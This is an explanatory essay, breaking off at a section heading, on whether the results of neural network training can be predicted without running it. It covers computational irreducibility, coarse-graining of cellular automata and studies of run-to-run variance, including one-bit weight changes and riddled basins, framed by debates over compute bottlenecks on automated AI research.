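# Computational irreducibility and run-to-run variance as limits on predicting neural network training

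## The claim that training must be run to be known

Training a neural network means adjusting a very large set of numbers, step by step, until the network can do something useful, such as write text or code. For the largest networks this takes weeks or months on a cluster of specialised processors, and researchers disagree about how much anyone can know of the result before the run ends. Engineers make similar predictions about bridges before building them, but some people in machine learning think nobody will ever be able to predict how a large training run will turn out without doing the run, however good the theory becomes.

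Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) has an imagined sceptic put this view in its plainest form: machine learning is empirical, and "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." (Forethought, a research organisation, goes on to dispute what the sceptic concludes from this.)

The question was once mainly about research budgets, but it has become more pressing because AI systems now do a good part of AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and consider whether further automation could compress years of progress into months. They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's hardware could sustain the equivalent of millions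 of top researchers.

Experiments would still need compute, the arithmetic that the hardware performs, and a large training run can take three months or more. If researchers can learn a run's result only by doing the run, a million brilliant ones wait just as long as a hundred ordinary ones. Economists would then call thought and compute complements, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how self-improvement would fizzle out in that case. If researchers can instead work out most results beforehand, compute limits them much less.

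Almost no one expects experiments to become unnecessary. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even the best reasoner in the world, with as much general knowledge as everyone else combined, could only choose better experiments. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, is more optimistic about intelligence, on the grounds that a smarter researcher learns more from each experiment and runs faster ones. The two differ on how much a researcher can know without a run, and judging that requires knowing what a run consists of.

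### What happens in a training run

A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and training adjusts them. Model size usually means the number of weights. The weights start out random, so the model's predictions are worthless at first.

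The loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. At each position in the training text, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, one in a hundred gives about 4.6, and a probability of one gives zero. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens.

Training lowers this average in small steps. At each step the computer draws a batch of text, measures the loss on it, and calculates the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. It then moves all the weights at once in the direction that reduces the loss. In the notation of Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, the simplest version of the step is

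θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

where θₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, Bₜ for the batch, L for the loss, ∇L for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, the factor that sets how far each step moves the weights. Large models use a refinement that rescales the gradient weight by weight, but the structure stays the same. The output of one step is the input of the next, and the procedure repeats.

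Hyperparameters are the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size. Researchers leave some other things to chance, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data, and a single number called the seed fixes all these random choices. During the run, the computer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which the run can resume.

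*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives training details for a family of models. The largest has about 375 billion weights, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. Its main stage of training covered 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps of about 33.6 million tokens each, with a peak learning rate of 0.00014 and a checkpoint about every 250 steps. This stage took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token.

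That main stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and picks up most of its knowledge. The K2 Team followed it with a shorter stage on about 1.9 trillion tokens of longer, more carefully chosen documents, and then with post-training, which improves the model at particular kinds of work. In post-training, the model attempted tasks such as searching for information or using software tools, a program scored the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Each later stage began from a checkpoint from the previous stage.

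Pretraining took most of the compute, so the K2 Team settled its key decisions beforehand with small experiments. A small run used to predict the result of a large one is called a proxy run. Relying on proxy runs assumes that small runs are informative about large ones, which is part of what the sceptic doubts.

### The argument

A biologist has to infer the rules that govern a cell from observation, whereas a deep learning researcher wrote the rules of training and can record every weight at every step. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) emphasises this advantage and attributes the difficulty of understanding training to complexity, because the parts of the system interact in ways that are "nonlinear, coupled, and high-dimensional". Simon, Kunin and colleagues think that regularities underlie this complexity. A sceptic could start from the same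 complexity and conclude that the outcome of training can be known only by running it.

1. Training is a long nonlinear computation, and there is no shortcut to its end.
2. Small differences between runs grow as training goes on.
3. Large runs fail in ways that small runs do not show.
4. Therefore, anyone who wants to know the outcome of a large run has to carry it out and look.

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less computation than the process itself takes. The Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* describes this as being unable to "jump ahead". Compound interest does allow jumping ahead. A bank can use a formula to calculate a savings account's balance after thirty years without working through each year, because every year multiplies the balance by the same number. In training, by contrast, the gradient depends on the current weights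 in a complicated way, so the effect of step 300,000 depends on where the previous 299,999 steps have led.

The claim could mean that nobody has found a way to predict the outcome of training without running it, or that no such way exists. The first, weaker claim describes the current state of theory, and a better theorist might overturn it. The sceptic needs the stronger claim, which is the only one that limits every possible researcher.

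The claim also holds that a researcher cannot predict a run from an approximate calculation or from the record of a nearly identical earlier run, because small differences grow during training. For example, a hypothetical discrepancy that grows by 0.1% per step would be about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 steps. *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) defends an extreme version of this view. It argues that starting points that lead to one solution can lie arbitrarily close to starting points that lead to a different one, so that even knowing the start much more precisely does little to help predict the end.

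Another method, which the K2 Team used, is to train small models and extrapolate. The sceptic objects that larger runs bring new problems. The loss may suddenly jump, a learning rate that suited the small model may ruin the large one, and faulty hardware has many chances to spoil a computation that runs on thousands of processors for months. Some methods may also work only on large models. One of the five AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) suggested that training on human ratings, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, might have done nothing for the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2. If so, a researcher who had tested the idea only on the small models would have dropped it.

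So the premises rule out three ways to learn the result of a large run without doing it: calculating it, inferring it from a similar run, and extrapolating it from smaller runs. The conclusion follows only if all three fail, because if any one of them works for what a researcher wants to know, she doesn't need to do the large run.

The claim also depends on what counts as carrying out a run. Forethought mentions a toy case, which it tentatively credits to Ryan Greenblatt, in which an unlimited number of AI researchers replace an experiment by doing the network's arithmetic in their heads. Forethought uses the case to show that thought can in principle substitute fully for compute, and in that limit it can. But by doing all the arithmetic, the researchers have still carried out the run. *You can't skip exploration* similarly says that perfect simulation only looks a bit like skipping the experiment.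 In most sciences a simulation can still save effort, because calculating the airflow over a wing takes less work than building the wing. Training is already a calculation, so a perfect simulation of it repeats the same calculation. To avoid the run, a researcher needs a shorter calculation that gives the same answer, or enough of it.

A researcher may also be willing to do part of the run before predicting the rest. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that human researchers read a run's settings, watch the first stretch of its loss curve and stop it early if it looks poor, while today's AI research agents train every run to the end. The paper's benchmark tests whether language models can learn to judge runs early too. A model is given the first 20% of a real training run, together with its settings, description and code, and forecasts the rest. Success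 would make the compute limit much less serious, since the remaining 80% of a run uses most of its compute, but it would not refute a sceptic who says that nobody can know the outcome before the run starts.

### Which outcome, and of how many runs

The argument is persuasive partly because the word "outcome" in its conclusion is ambiguous. It could refer to at least three different things a researcher might want to predict.

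The most demanding thing to predict is the exact weights, of which K2-Horizon's largest model has 375 billion. Few people need these for their own sake. Two networks can even have different weights and behave identically, because reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any output.

Developers care much more about the average loss, a single number. Describing a trained network by its loss is an example of coarse-graining, which means keeping a few averaged quantities and discarding the details. Physicists do this when they give the pressure of a gas and ignore the paths of its molecules, and Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to do the same. They say it should not try to describe everything, since a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world.

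Users and people worried about safety mostly want to know about particular abilities and behaviours, such as whether the model can repair a certain kind of software fault, or whether it cheats when it cannot. These are far coarser than the weights. But training directly reduces only the loss, so forecasting an ability also requires an account of how the ability depends on the loss and on whatever else matters. Simon and colleagues compare the study of behaviour to psychology and their own theory to physics, and concede that the two are far apart.

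The argument may hold for one of these targets and fail for another. Even if small differences grow until two runs have entirely different weights, the runs can still have the same loss, just as two boxes of the same gas can have the same pressure although their molecules follow different paths. And even if the loss is predictable, some abilities may not be. To assess a claim that training is unpredictable, we therefore first need to know which of its results the claim is about.

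The second question is whether the claim is about one run or many. Farid notes that the training step is a deterministic map if every step uses all the data, and a random one if each step uses a randomly drawn batch, as happens in practice. A recipe here means everything about a run except its seed. Each seed gives one result, so running the same recipe with a hundred seeds gives a hundred results, scattered over some range. Predicting a run means predicting one of these results, while predicting the distribution means predicting where they centre, how widely they scatter, and how often a run goes badly wrong.

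| What one predicts | For one run | For many runs of one recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Every weight at the end of training | Statistics of the weights, such as their typical size in each layer |
| Average loss | The final loss of this model | The mean final loss and its spread across seeds |
| An ability or behaviour | Whether this model passes a given test | The share of models that pass it |

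A forecaster could know the distribution of outcomes across training runs and still be unable to predict the next run, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn next year without knowing which ones. How much this matters depends on how widely the outcomes vary. If a hundred seeds all give nearly the same loss, the distribution is enough to predict the loss of a single run. If one seed in twenty gives a ruined model, a developer who can afford only one run knows that it has a 5% chance of failing, but not whether it will fail.

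A researcher comparing two training recipes wants to know whether one is better in general, but a single run of each may mislead her if the random seeds alone could have produced the gap in results. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that this noise limits how good anyone can become at choosing experiments.

The growth of small differences is less of a threat to predicting a distribution of runs than to predicting a single run, because the differences may scatter individual results without shifting their average. The obvious way to learn the distribution is to repeat the run with many seeds, but this multiplies the cost, and developers can rarely afford it for a flagship model. They therefore have to learn about the spread of large runs mostly from theory or from repeated small runs, and small runs help only to the extent that the sceptic is wrong about what changes with scale.

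## Computational irreducibility and what it rules out

The claim that training has no shortcut goes back to the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), he conjectured that most physical systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find their state after a million steps is to work through all million steps.

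In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram conjectures that nearly every process whose behaviour does not become constant or repetitive can carry out any computation, if it starts in the right state. No computer can do more than that, so a computer trying to predict such a process has no advantage over it. As Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) points out in *Setting the Demons Loose*, mathematicians have proved this ability for only a few systems.

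An irreducible system would be hard to predict even for someone who knew its state and laws perfectly, because the prediction would require so much calculation. Chaos instead limits prediction by magnifying small errors in measuring a system's present state, which is part of why weather is hard to forecast. The idea of irreducibility suits neural network training because researchers know the rules and the starting point exactly.

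### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Wolfram developed the idea of computational irreducibility by studying cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white, that changes in steps. A cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings and a rule sets the new colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255 by reading each rule's eight outcomes as a binary number.

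In Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and otherwise turns white. Suppose the first row has a single black cell. If the cells held numbers and each new cell were the sum of its two neighbours, the rows would form Pascal's triangle, whose entries are the binomial coefficients. Rule 90 keeps only whether each entry is odd or even. After t steps, the cell x places to the right of the centre is therefore

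a(t, x) = C(t, k) mod 2, with k = (t + x)/2

if t + x is even, and white if t + x is odd. Here C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from t, and a value of 1 means black.

We don't even need to compute the binomial coefficient, which can be enormous. C(t, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same place in the binary form of t. For example, 64 in binary is a 1 followed by six zeros, and one million also has a 1 in that place, so the cell with k = 64 in row one million is black. The cell with k = 65 is white, because 65 ends in a 1 in binary and one million ends in a 0. Comparing twenty binary digits is enough to find a cell's color, while a simulation needs about a trillion cell updates to reach the same row, by the count in Zwirn and Delahaye's *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011).

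Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell turns black if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. From a single black cell this produces a highly irregular pattern, and nobody has found a comparable formula for it or proved that none exists. Zwirn and Delahaye list Rule 30 as a candidate for irreducibility, along with the function that gives the nth prime number, but they leave proving that any explicit example is irreducible as an open problem.

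A system can look irregular without being irreducible. Rule 90 looks random when started from a random row, and Tabatabaei Ghomi uses it to illustrate the random-looking class of automata. The formula still works, because each black cell in the first row produces its own triangle and the triangles overlap, with black cells cancelling in pairs. Rule 90 also shows that a system can be sensitive to small changes without being irreducible. Recolouring one cell in the first row changes cells across an ever wider region, but anyone can calculate which ones. Showing that small differences grow during training is therefore not enough to show that training has no shortcut.

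### A precise definition

Wolfram's idea is hard to test because it is unclear what counts as working through the steps. If it meant passing through exactly the same states as the system, a program that stored each state in a slightly altered form would not count. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore treat a sequence of such altered states as the same path. Their definition covers any function f(n) on the whole numbers, such as one that gives the nth row of an automaton.

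Let T(n) be the time taken by the most efficient program that computes f(1), f(2) and so on in order up to f(n). Another program approximates this procedure if, on its way to f(n), it writes down intermediate results r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, from which one fixed decoder can quickly recover f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on. The decoding time must become negligible compared with T(n)/n, the average time per step, as n grows. The function is computationally irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n is an approximation in this sense. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) summarizes this as meaning that nobody can compute f(n) without following roughly the same path as someone who computes all the earlier values.

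Zwirn and Delahaye then prove that no method of computing an irreducible function is more than a constant factor faster than computing all its values in order. By definition, any program that computes the function passes through intermediate results that are easy to decode, so a programmer can make it decode and write out every f(i) along the way. The altered program computes all the values in order, so it cannot be more than a constant factor faster than the most efficient program that does this. The original takes almost as long as the altered program, so the same limit applies to it.

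For training, f(n) could be the exact weights after n steps. Nobody has shown that this function is irreducible for any training recipe developers use. The definition also requires a program that works for every n. Zwirn and Delahaye note that for a single finite result, the fastest program is always one that prints the answer. This does not help a researcher who has yet to find the answer, but it means their theorem concerns how the computing time needed for prediction grows with the length of a run. The theorem gives no minimum time for predicting any particular run.

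### Wolfram's models of machine learning

Wolfram applied the idea to neural networks in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024). He wanted models simple enough to visualize completely, so he replaced the network with a grid of cells that he calls a rule array. Each row determines the next, as in a cellular automaton, but each cell can follow either of two rules. The choice of rule at each cell acts as a weight.

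Wolfram's program trained an array by changing the rule at one random cell at a time and keeping each change unless it made the result worse. In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that survived for exactly 30 steps. The program tried 1,705 changes, and 780 of them contributed to the final array. In another, it made 50,000 changes to teach an array a simple mathematical function from examples. Different sequences of random changes led to different arrays, and Wolfram could not recognise a mechanism in most of them, even when an engineer could have built a simple mechanism for the same task.

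Wolfram concludes that training finds a complicated computation that happens to perform the task, rather than constructing an orderly mechanism. He thinks the search succeeds because irreducibility makes the effects of changes random enough to free the search wherever it gets stuck. But he also thinks irreducibility prevents any general explanation of how a trained network works, so he does not expect machine learning to have the kind of traditional mathematical science that Simon, Kunin and colleagues hope for.

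Wolfram's experiments are weak evidence for these claims. He does not prove that any of his arrays is irreducible, but infers it from how complicated they look and from his general conjecture. Rule 90 shows that behavior can look complicated and still be reducible. His arrays are also tiny, and he trains them by making random changes, which is very different from gradient descent. In the function-learning task, a rule that always made the single best change, which is closer to gradient descent, quickly got stuck.

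More importantly, his main claim is about explaining a finished network, which is a different task from forecasting the result of training. His experiments are rather encouraging about forecasting. The final array depended on the random changes, but nearly every sequence of changes produced an array that computed the function accurately. Someone who had watched a few runs could have confidently predicted that training would succeed.

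Wolfram concedes that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", and he mentions the smooth training curves of large systems as an example. He doubts that such regularities will reveal much about how a network processes information, but a researcher needs only the curve to forecast the loss.

### Predicting less than everything

Physicists looked for such pockets in cellular automata twenty years earlier. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), tried to coarse-grain all 256 rules. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with one coarse cell that summarised it. The attempt succeeded only if the coarse cells followed a rule of their own. If A is the original automaton, P the summary and B the coarse automaton, the condition is

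P(Aᴺ(x)) = B(P(x)) for every starting row x.

Running the original automaton for N steps and then summarising its state must give exactly the same result as summarising the state first and then running the coarse automaton for one step. When this holds, anyone who needs only the summary can run the coarse automaton instead, which takes less computation.

Rule 146, for example, produces a random-looking pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and made each coarse cell black only if all three were black. The coarse cells then follow Rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so black regions shrink from their ends. Suppose a stretch of 30 black cells fills ten blocks, with no all-black block on either side. It loses one coarse cell at each end per coarse step, so it disappears after five coarse steps, or 15 steps of Rule 146. This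 forecast is exact, but it leaves out the complicated pattern around the stretch.

In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld used the same example, Rule 146, and altered a few cells in the starting row in a way that left the summary unchanged. The difference spread through the detailed pattern without limit, but the coarse pattern stayed exactly the same. Two training runs with different weights but the same loss would be similar.

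Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, but some of these successes are trivial. The best-known example is Rule 110. It can carry out any computation, so they count it as proven irreducible, though Zwirn and Delahaye, whose definition is stricter, call it only a candidate. Rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so a coarse cell that is black only for that sequence will always be white after the first step. This prediction is correct but trivial. The 2006 paper has a better example, a 14-colour automaton that can simulate every other automaton. If its cells are grouped in pairs and the unspecified parts of its rule are chosen in a particular way, it reduces to a four-colour automaton in which nothing ever changes. The coarse version correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything else.

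Rule 30 was among the 16 rules for which no coarse-graining had been found. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) developed a much faster search and extended the block size from four to seven, looking for coarse-grainings that turn one two-colour rule into another. They found 56 new ones, but none for Rule 30, and they know of no method for proving that a rule has none at any block size. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that the obstacle is limited computing power. They argue that almost every automaton simplifies at a large enough scale, because the rule for large blocks is a short rule applied many times and so contains little information. Their numerical experiments support this, but they have no proof.

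These results show that an irreducible system can still be predictable in some respects, but they don't show that a forecaster can choose which ones. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried many possible summaries and kept the ones that worked. A developer needs to predict a particular summary, either the loss or some ability, and it may not follow a simple rule.

### Accuracy and degree

Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several ways to make Wolfram's claim precise and argues that, on each, irreducibility rules out prediction only by the strictest standards. One version relies on the halting problem, Turing's result that no single program can tell, for every program and input, whether the computation will ever stop. This result still allows many programs that each predict a large class of cases. Another version places prediction among problems with no known fast exact method. But people solve many such problems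 well enough with fast approximate methods, for example when they plan a delivery route that is short but perhaps not the shortest.

Scientists do not normally require predictions to be exact. If the temperature reaches 14 degrees, a forecast of 14.5 was better than a forecast of 16, although neither was exact. A forecast of a model's final loss can also be useful despite some error. Its usefulness depends on how much error the researcher can tolerate, which the irreducibility of the exact weights does not determine.

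The amount of computation needed to predict a run is also a matter of degree, but irreducibility is a yes-or-no property. The theorem of Zwirn and Delahaye ignores constant factors, so training could be irreducible in their sense even if someone could predict every run with a thousandth of the computation. A saving that large would remove most of the problem for a developer. Real irreducible systems may also allow partial savings. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that many blocks of cells can never appear in Rule 110 after its first few steps, so a table giving the next state of every 21-cell block can be cut to about 3% of its full size with no loss of accuracy. Wolfram calls such savings "superficial reducibility", but Israeli and Goldenfeld remark that nobody has defined which reducibility counts as superficial.

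Still, the sceptic can fairly reply to the argument from accuracy that asking for less information does not always make a prediction easier. Zwirn and Delahaye designed their definition to cover functions whose only values are 0 and 1, so even a yes-or-no answer could be irreducible. The colour of Rule 30's centre cell in a given row is a single bit, and nobody knows a shortcut for computing it. The share of black cells in the centre column is much easier to forecast, because the irregularities of individual cells largely cancel out. In long simulations it stays very close to one half, although nobody has proved that it always will. The loss benefits from the same cancellation because it is an average over many tokens. Whether a model can do one particular thing may be harder to predict, like the colour of one cell.

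### What complexity theory proves about training

In *On the Universality of Deep Learning* (2020), Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon prove that gradient descent on a suitable network can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They construct a network and initial weights so that the steps of training imitate the steps of the other algorithm. Gradient descent can therefore carry out a very wide range of computations, so one fast method probably could not forecast every conceivable training run.

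But Abbe and Sandon built these networks specifically for their proof. Developers start from random weights and train on text that people wrote, and the theorem does not show that such runs contain hard computations of this kind. A worst-case result shows that no forecaster can succeed on every run, but not how often forecasts will fail on the runs that matter in practice.

Another theorem sounds more damaging than it is. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* (2021), study the problem of deciding whether a given network has any weights that bring its error on given examples below some threshold. They prove that this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. (Computer scientists write the class of such problems as ∃R, and think that no fast method solves all of them.)

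Gradient descent takes a fixed number of steps from a given start and stops wherever they lead, even if much better weights exist elsewhere. Running it shows where it ends, and the computation required grows in proportion to the number of steps. So even if finding the best possible weights is infeasible, predicting the result of gradient descent is never harder than a training run, and perhaps much easier.

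### What the sceptic would have to show

To establish that irreducibility limits forecasts of the final loss, someone would have to show that no calculation using much less compute than the run gives that loss to the accuracy researchers need. The result would have to hold for ordinary networks, with random initial weights and real data, at the sizes developers train. It would also have to cover forecasts based on runs that use less compute, since training a small model is itself a calculation. This condition is the hardest to meet, because scaling laws describe a large run by its size, data and loss, without using its weights. An irreducible system can allow such coarse descriptions, and a sceptic would have to explain why scaling laws should stop working.

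There might be a more promising argument for a limit on predicting abilities. Suppose an ability depends on details of the weights that the average loss doesn't reflect. Two runs could then have the same loss even though only one has the ability, and the loss couldn't be used to tell which. Establishing a limit would also require ruling out every other measurement that takes little compute, including tests of the model partway through training. And a result about single runs would leave open how often a recipe produces the ability across many seeds, which may be as easy to estimate as the share of black cells in Rule 30.

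## Tiny changes that lead to different networks

Sensitivity to small changes could make forecasts inaccurate if they rely on an approximate calculation or on the record of a nearly identical run, but it doesn't make training irreducible, as the example of Rule 90 showed.

### How differences grow

Suppose two runs use the same data in the same order, but their weights differ by a small amount δₜ at step t. Subtracting one run's training step from the other's gives, to a good approximation,

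δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηH) δₜ

Here η is the learning rate and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a difference unchanged. H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. The matrix I − ηH is called the Jacobian of the training step.

In a direction where the loss has curvature h, one step with learning rate η multiplies the difference between two runs by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 5 halves the difference, while a curvature of −1, as on the top of a hill, makes it grow by 10%. A curvature of 25 gives a factor of −1.5, because both runs overshoot the bottom of a steep valley and land further apart on the other side. Differences shrink only where the curvature is between 0 and 2/η, so they shrink in fewer directions when the learning rate is higher.

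The curvature changes as the weights move, so researchers average the growth over many steps. Farid uses the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which over K steps is

Λ = (1/K) ln(|δ_K| / |δ₀|)

A positive exponent means that the difference grows exponentially on average, and this sensitivity is characteristic of chaos. A difference that grows by 0.1% per step has an exponent of about 0.001. At that rate, making the initial error ten times smaller extends the forecast by only about 2,300 steps, and the next 2,300 steps require another tenfold reduction. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this kind of growth in a simple model of the atmosphere in 1963.

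*Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports the exponent for a small network started from many different random weights. Differences grew exponentially for about the first 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. The share of starts with a positive exponent depended on the learning rate, and the network reached 90% accuracy fastest near the rate at which that share reached 100%. According to a follow-up, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), lower rates made learning slow and much higher ones made it unstable.

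*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies a simpler problem, matrix factorisation, in which gradient descent is used to find matrices whose product is a given matrix. It proves that near the highest learning rate at which gradient descent converges, arbitrarily small changes to the starting point can lead to substantially different results, while lower learning rates are stable. Developers could therefore avoid much of the chaos in training by choosing a lower learning rate, but few would want to train that slowly.

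### One bit in one weight

A computer stores each weight to a limited number of digits, so there is a smallest possible change to a weight. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network to sort small photographs into ten classes. They then repeated the run, changing only the last binary digit of one weight in the first layer. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

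After one epoch, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap grew to 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 after three, when one network scored 41.27% and the other 30.85%. But after all 500 epochs, the original network scored 90.0% and the altered one 90.12%. The early gap was probably large because accuracy was rising quickly and one run was briefly ahead.

Summers and Dinneen also trained 100 networks that each had a different one-bit change. Their results varied almost as much as those of networks trained with every source of randomness varied, including all the initial weights. The standard deviation of final accuracy was 0.21 points in the one-bit group and 0.26 in the fully varied group. Two networks from the one-bit group gave different answers on 10.6% of the test images on average, compared with 10.7% for two from the fully varied group.

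In the same test on a small language model, two models that differed at the start by one bit disagreed about the most likely next word 17.7% of the time. Their perplexity, the exponential of the loss, had a standard deviation of only 0.19 around a typical value of about 75.5. That is a spread of roughly 0.0025 in a loss of about 4.3, so one run would have been an excellent guide to the next run's loss but a poor guide to its individual predictions.

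Networks with no hidden layer did not have this instability. After a one-bit change, they still gave identical answers on every test image. Their loss is shaped like a bowl, with no hilltops where similar runs could diverge. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back.

### When in training a change matters

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when training is most sensitive to small changes. They trained a network up to some step, copied it, and slightly disturbed the copy's weights. Then they trained both networks to the end on the same data in the same order, so any divergence came from the disturbance.

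They measured the divergence in four ways. The simplest was the distance between the two sets of weights. The second was the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises above a straight line between the two networks' own losses as one network's weights are gradually blended into the other's. Two networks in the same valley of the loss have no barrier between them. Reordering a network's units changes its weights but not its behaviour, so the third measure was the barrier after reordering one network to match the other as closely as they could. The fourth compared the networks' internal responses to the same images.

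In a 20-layer image network, changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a large barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect once training was 0.5% complete (about step 125 of 25,000). Halfway through, only a disturbance a tenth the size of the initial weights still produced a barrier. Reordering the units didn't lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions, although a better matching method might have found an ordering that did. Longer warm-up (a gradual increase of the learning rate at the start), larger batches and wider, shallower networks all reduced the sensitivity, but no tested combination removed it. The networks still ended with accuracies between 88% and 90% across all these settings.

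Summers and Dinneen seem to have found the opposite about timing. When they switched on the usual randomness only after 50 of their 500 epochs, final accuracy varied nearly as much as before. However, they introduced new randomness at every later step, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights once. The two studies also measured different things. Two networks in the same valley can still classify some images differently, so training may settle the valley early but many of the classifications later.

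Kwok and colleagues also found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. This fits badly with the exponential phase in *Leveraging chaotic transients*, though the networks and training procedures were different, and exponential growth can last only while a difference is small. An exponent measured in one short phase is therefore a poor basis for extrapolating over a whole run.

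Their results on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a narrower task, matter more for today's language models. A pretrained network tolerated disturbances orders of magnitude larger than a randomly initialised one did. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable for image networks, but sometimes less stable for language models. The researchers fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, the last checkpoint had the largest barriers but also the best accuracy, 91% against 84% for the first. OLMo, a model with about a billion weights, also became less stable in some cases when fine-tuned on mathematics problems after longer pretraining.

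Fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint therefore may not end in the same valley. This is a problem for anyone who wants to merge models by averaging their weights, because the average of two networks on either side of a barrier works badly. It matters less to someone who only wants to know the accuracy.

### Riddled basins

In ordinary chaotic systems, knowing the starting state more precisely improves forecasts, though only slowly. Ly and Gong (2025) argue in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* that this added precision may hardly help at all in neural network training. They first released the paper as *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility*.

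An attractor is a set of states in which a process settles, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead there. Similarly, rain that falls well inside a river basin reaches the same river even if the wind moves it a few metres, and its destination is hard to predict only near the watershed. A riddled basin has no such interior, because any region around any of its points, however small, contains some volume that leads to a different attractor. This makes outcomes harder to predict than an ordinary fractal boundary does, because such a boundary has no volume and almost every point lies at some distance from it. Sohl-Dickstein (2024) found a boundary of this ordinary kind between settings that work and settings that fail, in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*.

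Ly and Gong demonstrate riddling in a four-weight network with two hidden units, each with one incoming and one outgoing weight. If the two units start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so training can never leave this set of states, which mathematicians call an invariant subspace. This network has a second invariant subspace, in which one unit's weights are the exact negatives of the other's. Runs that start elsewhere may approach either subspace, or their weights may grow without limit.

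Riddling arises if training inside one of these subspaces has a chaotic attractor that also draws in many runs from outside. The attractor must contain some exceptional states that training would revisit exactly after a fixed number of steps, and runs near these states must move away from the subspace. The escaping runs must also have another attractor to reach. Each exceptional state then has a thin wedge of starting points beside it that lead to the other attractor. Chaotic motion carries other runs into these wedges, so starting points that lead to the other attractor are scattered through the whole basin.

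To measure how much precision helps, Ly and Gong trained 10,000 pairs of networks at each of several distances ε between the two starts, and counted the fraction f(ε) that reached different destinations. They fitted

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

where φ is the uncertainty exponent. If φ were 1, halving the distance would halve the fraction. In general, halving the fraction requires a distance 2^(1/φ) times smaller. The first version of the paper gave an exponent of 0.0126, and 2^(1/0.0126) is about 8 × 10²³, so precision would have to improve by about 24 orders of magnitude. The current version gives 0.080 at a learning rate of 2.7, which brings the requirement down to a factor of about 5,800, or almost four orders of magnitude. That is still a terrible return on precision, but it is a very different number. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, which leaves room for an improvement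 of four orders of magnitude and none for 24.

The learning rate affects riddling too. The four-weight network shows no riddling at a rate of 0.1, and at a rate of 1 only some regions are riddled.

### From four weights to twelve thousand

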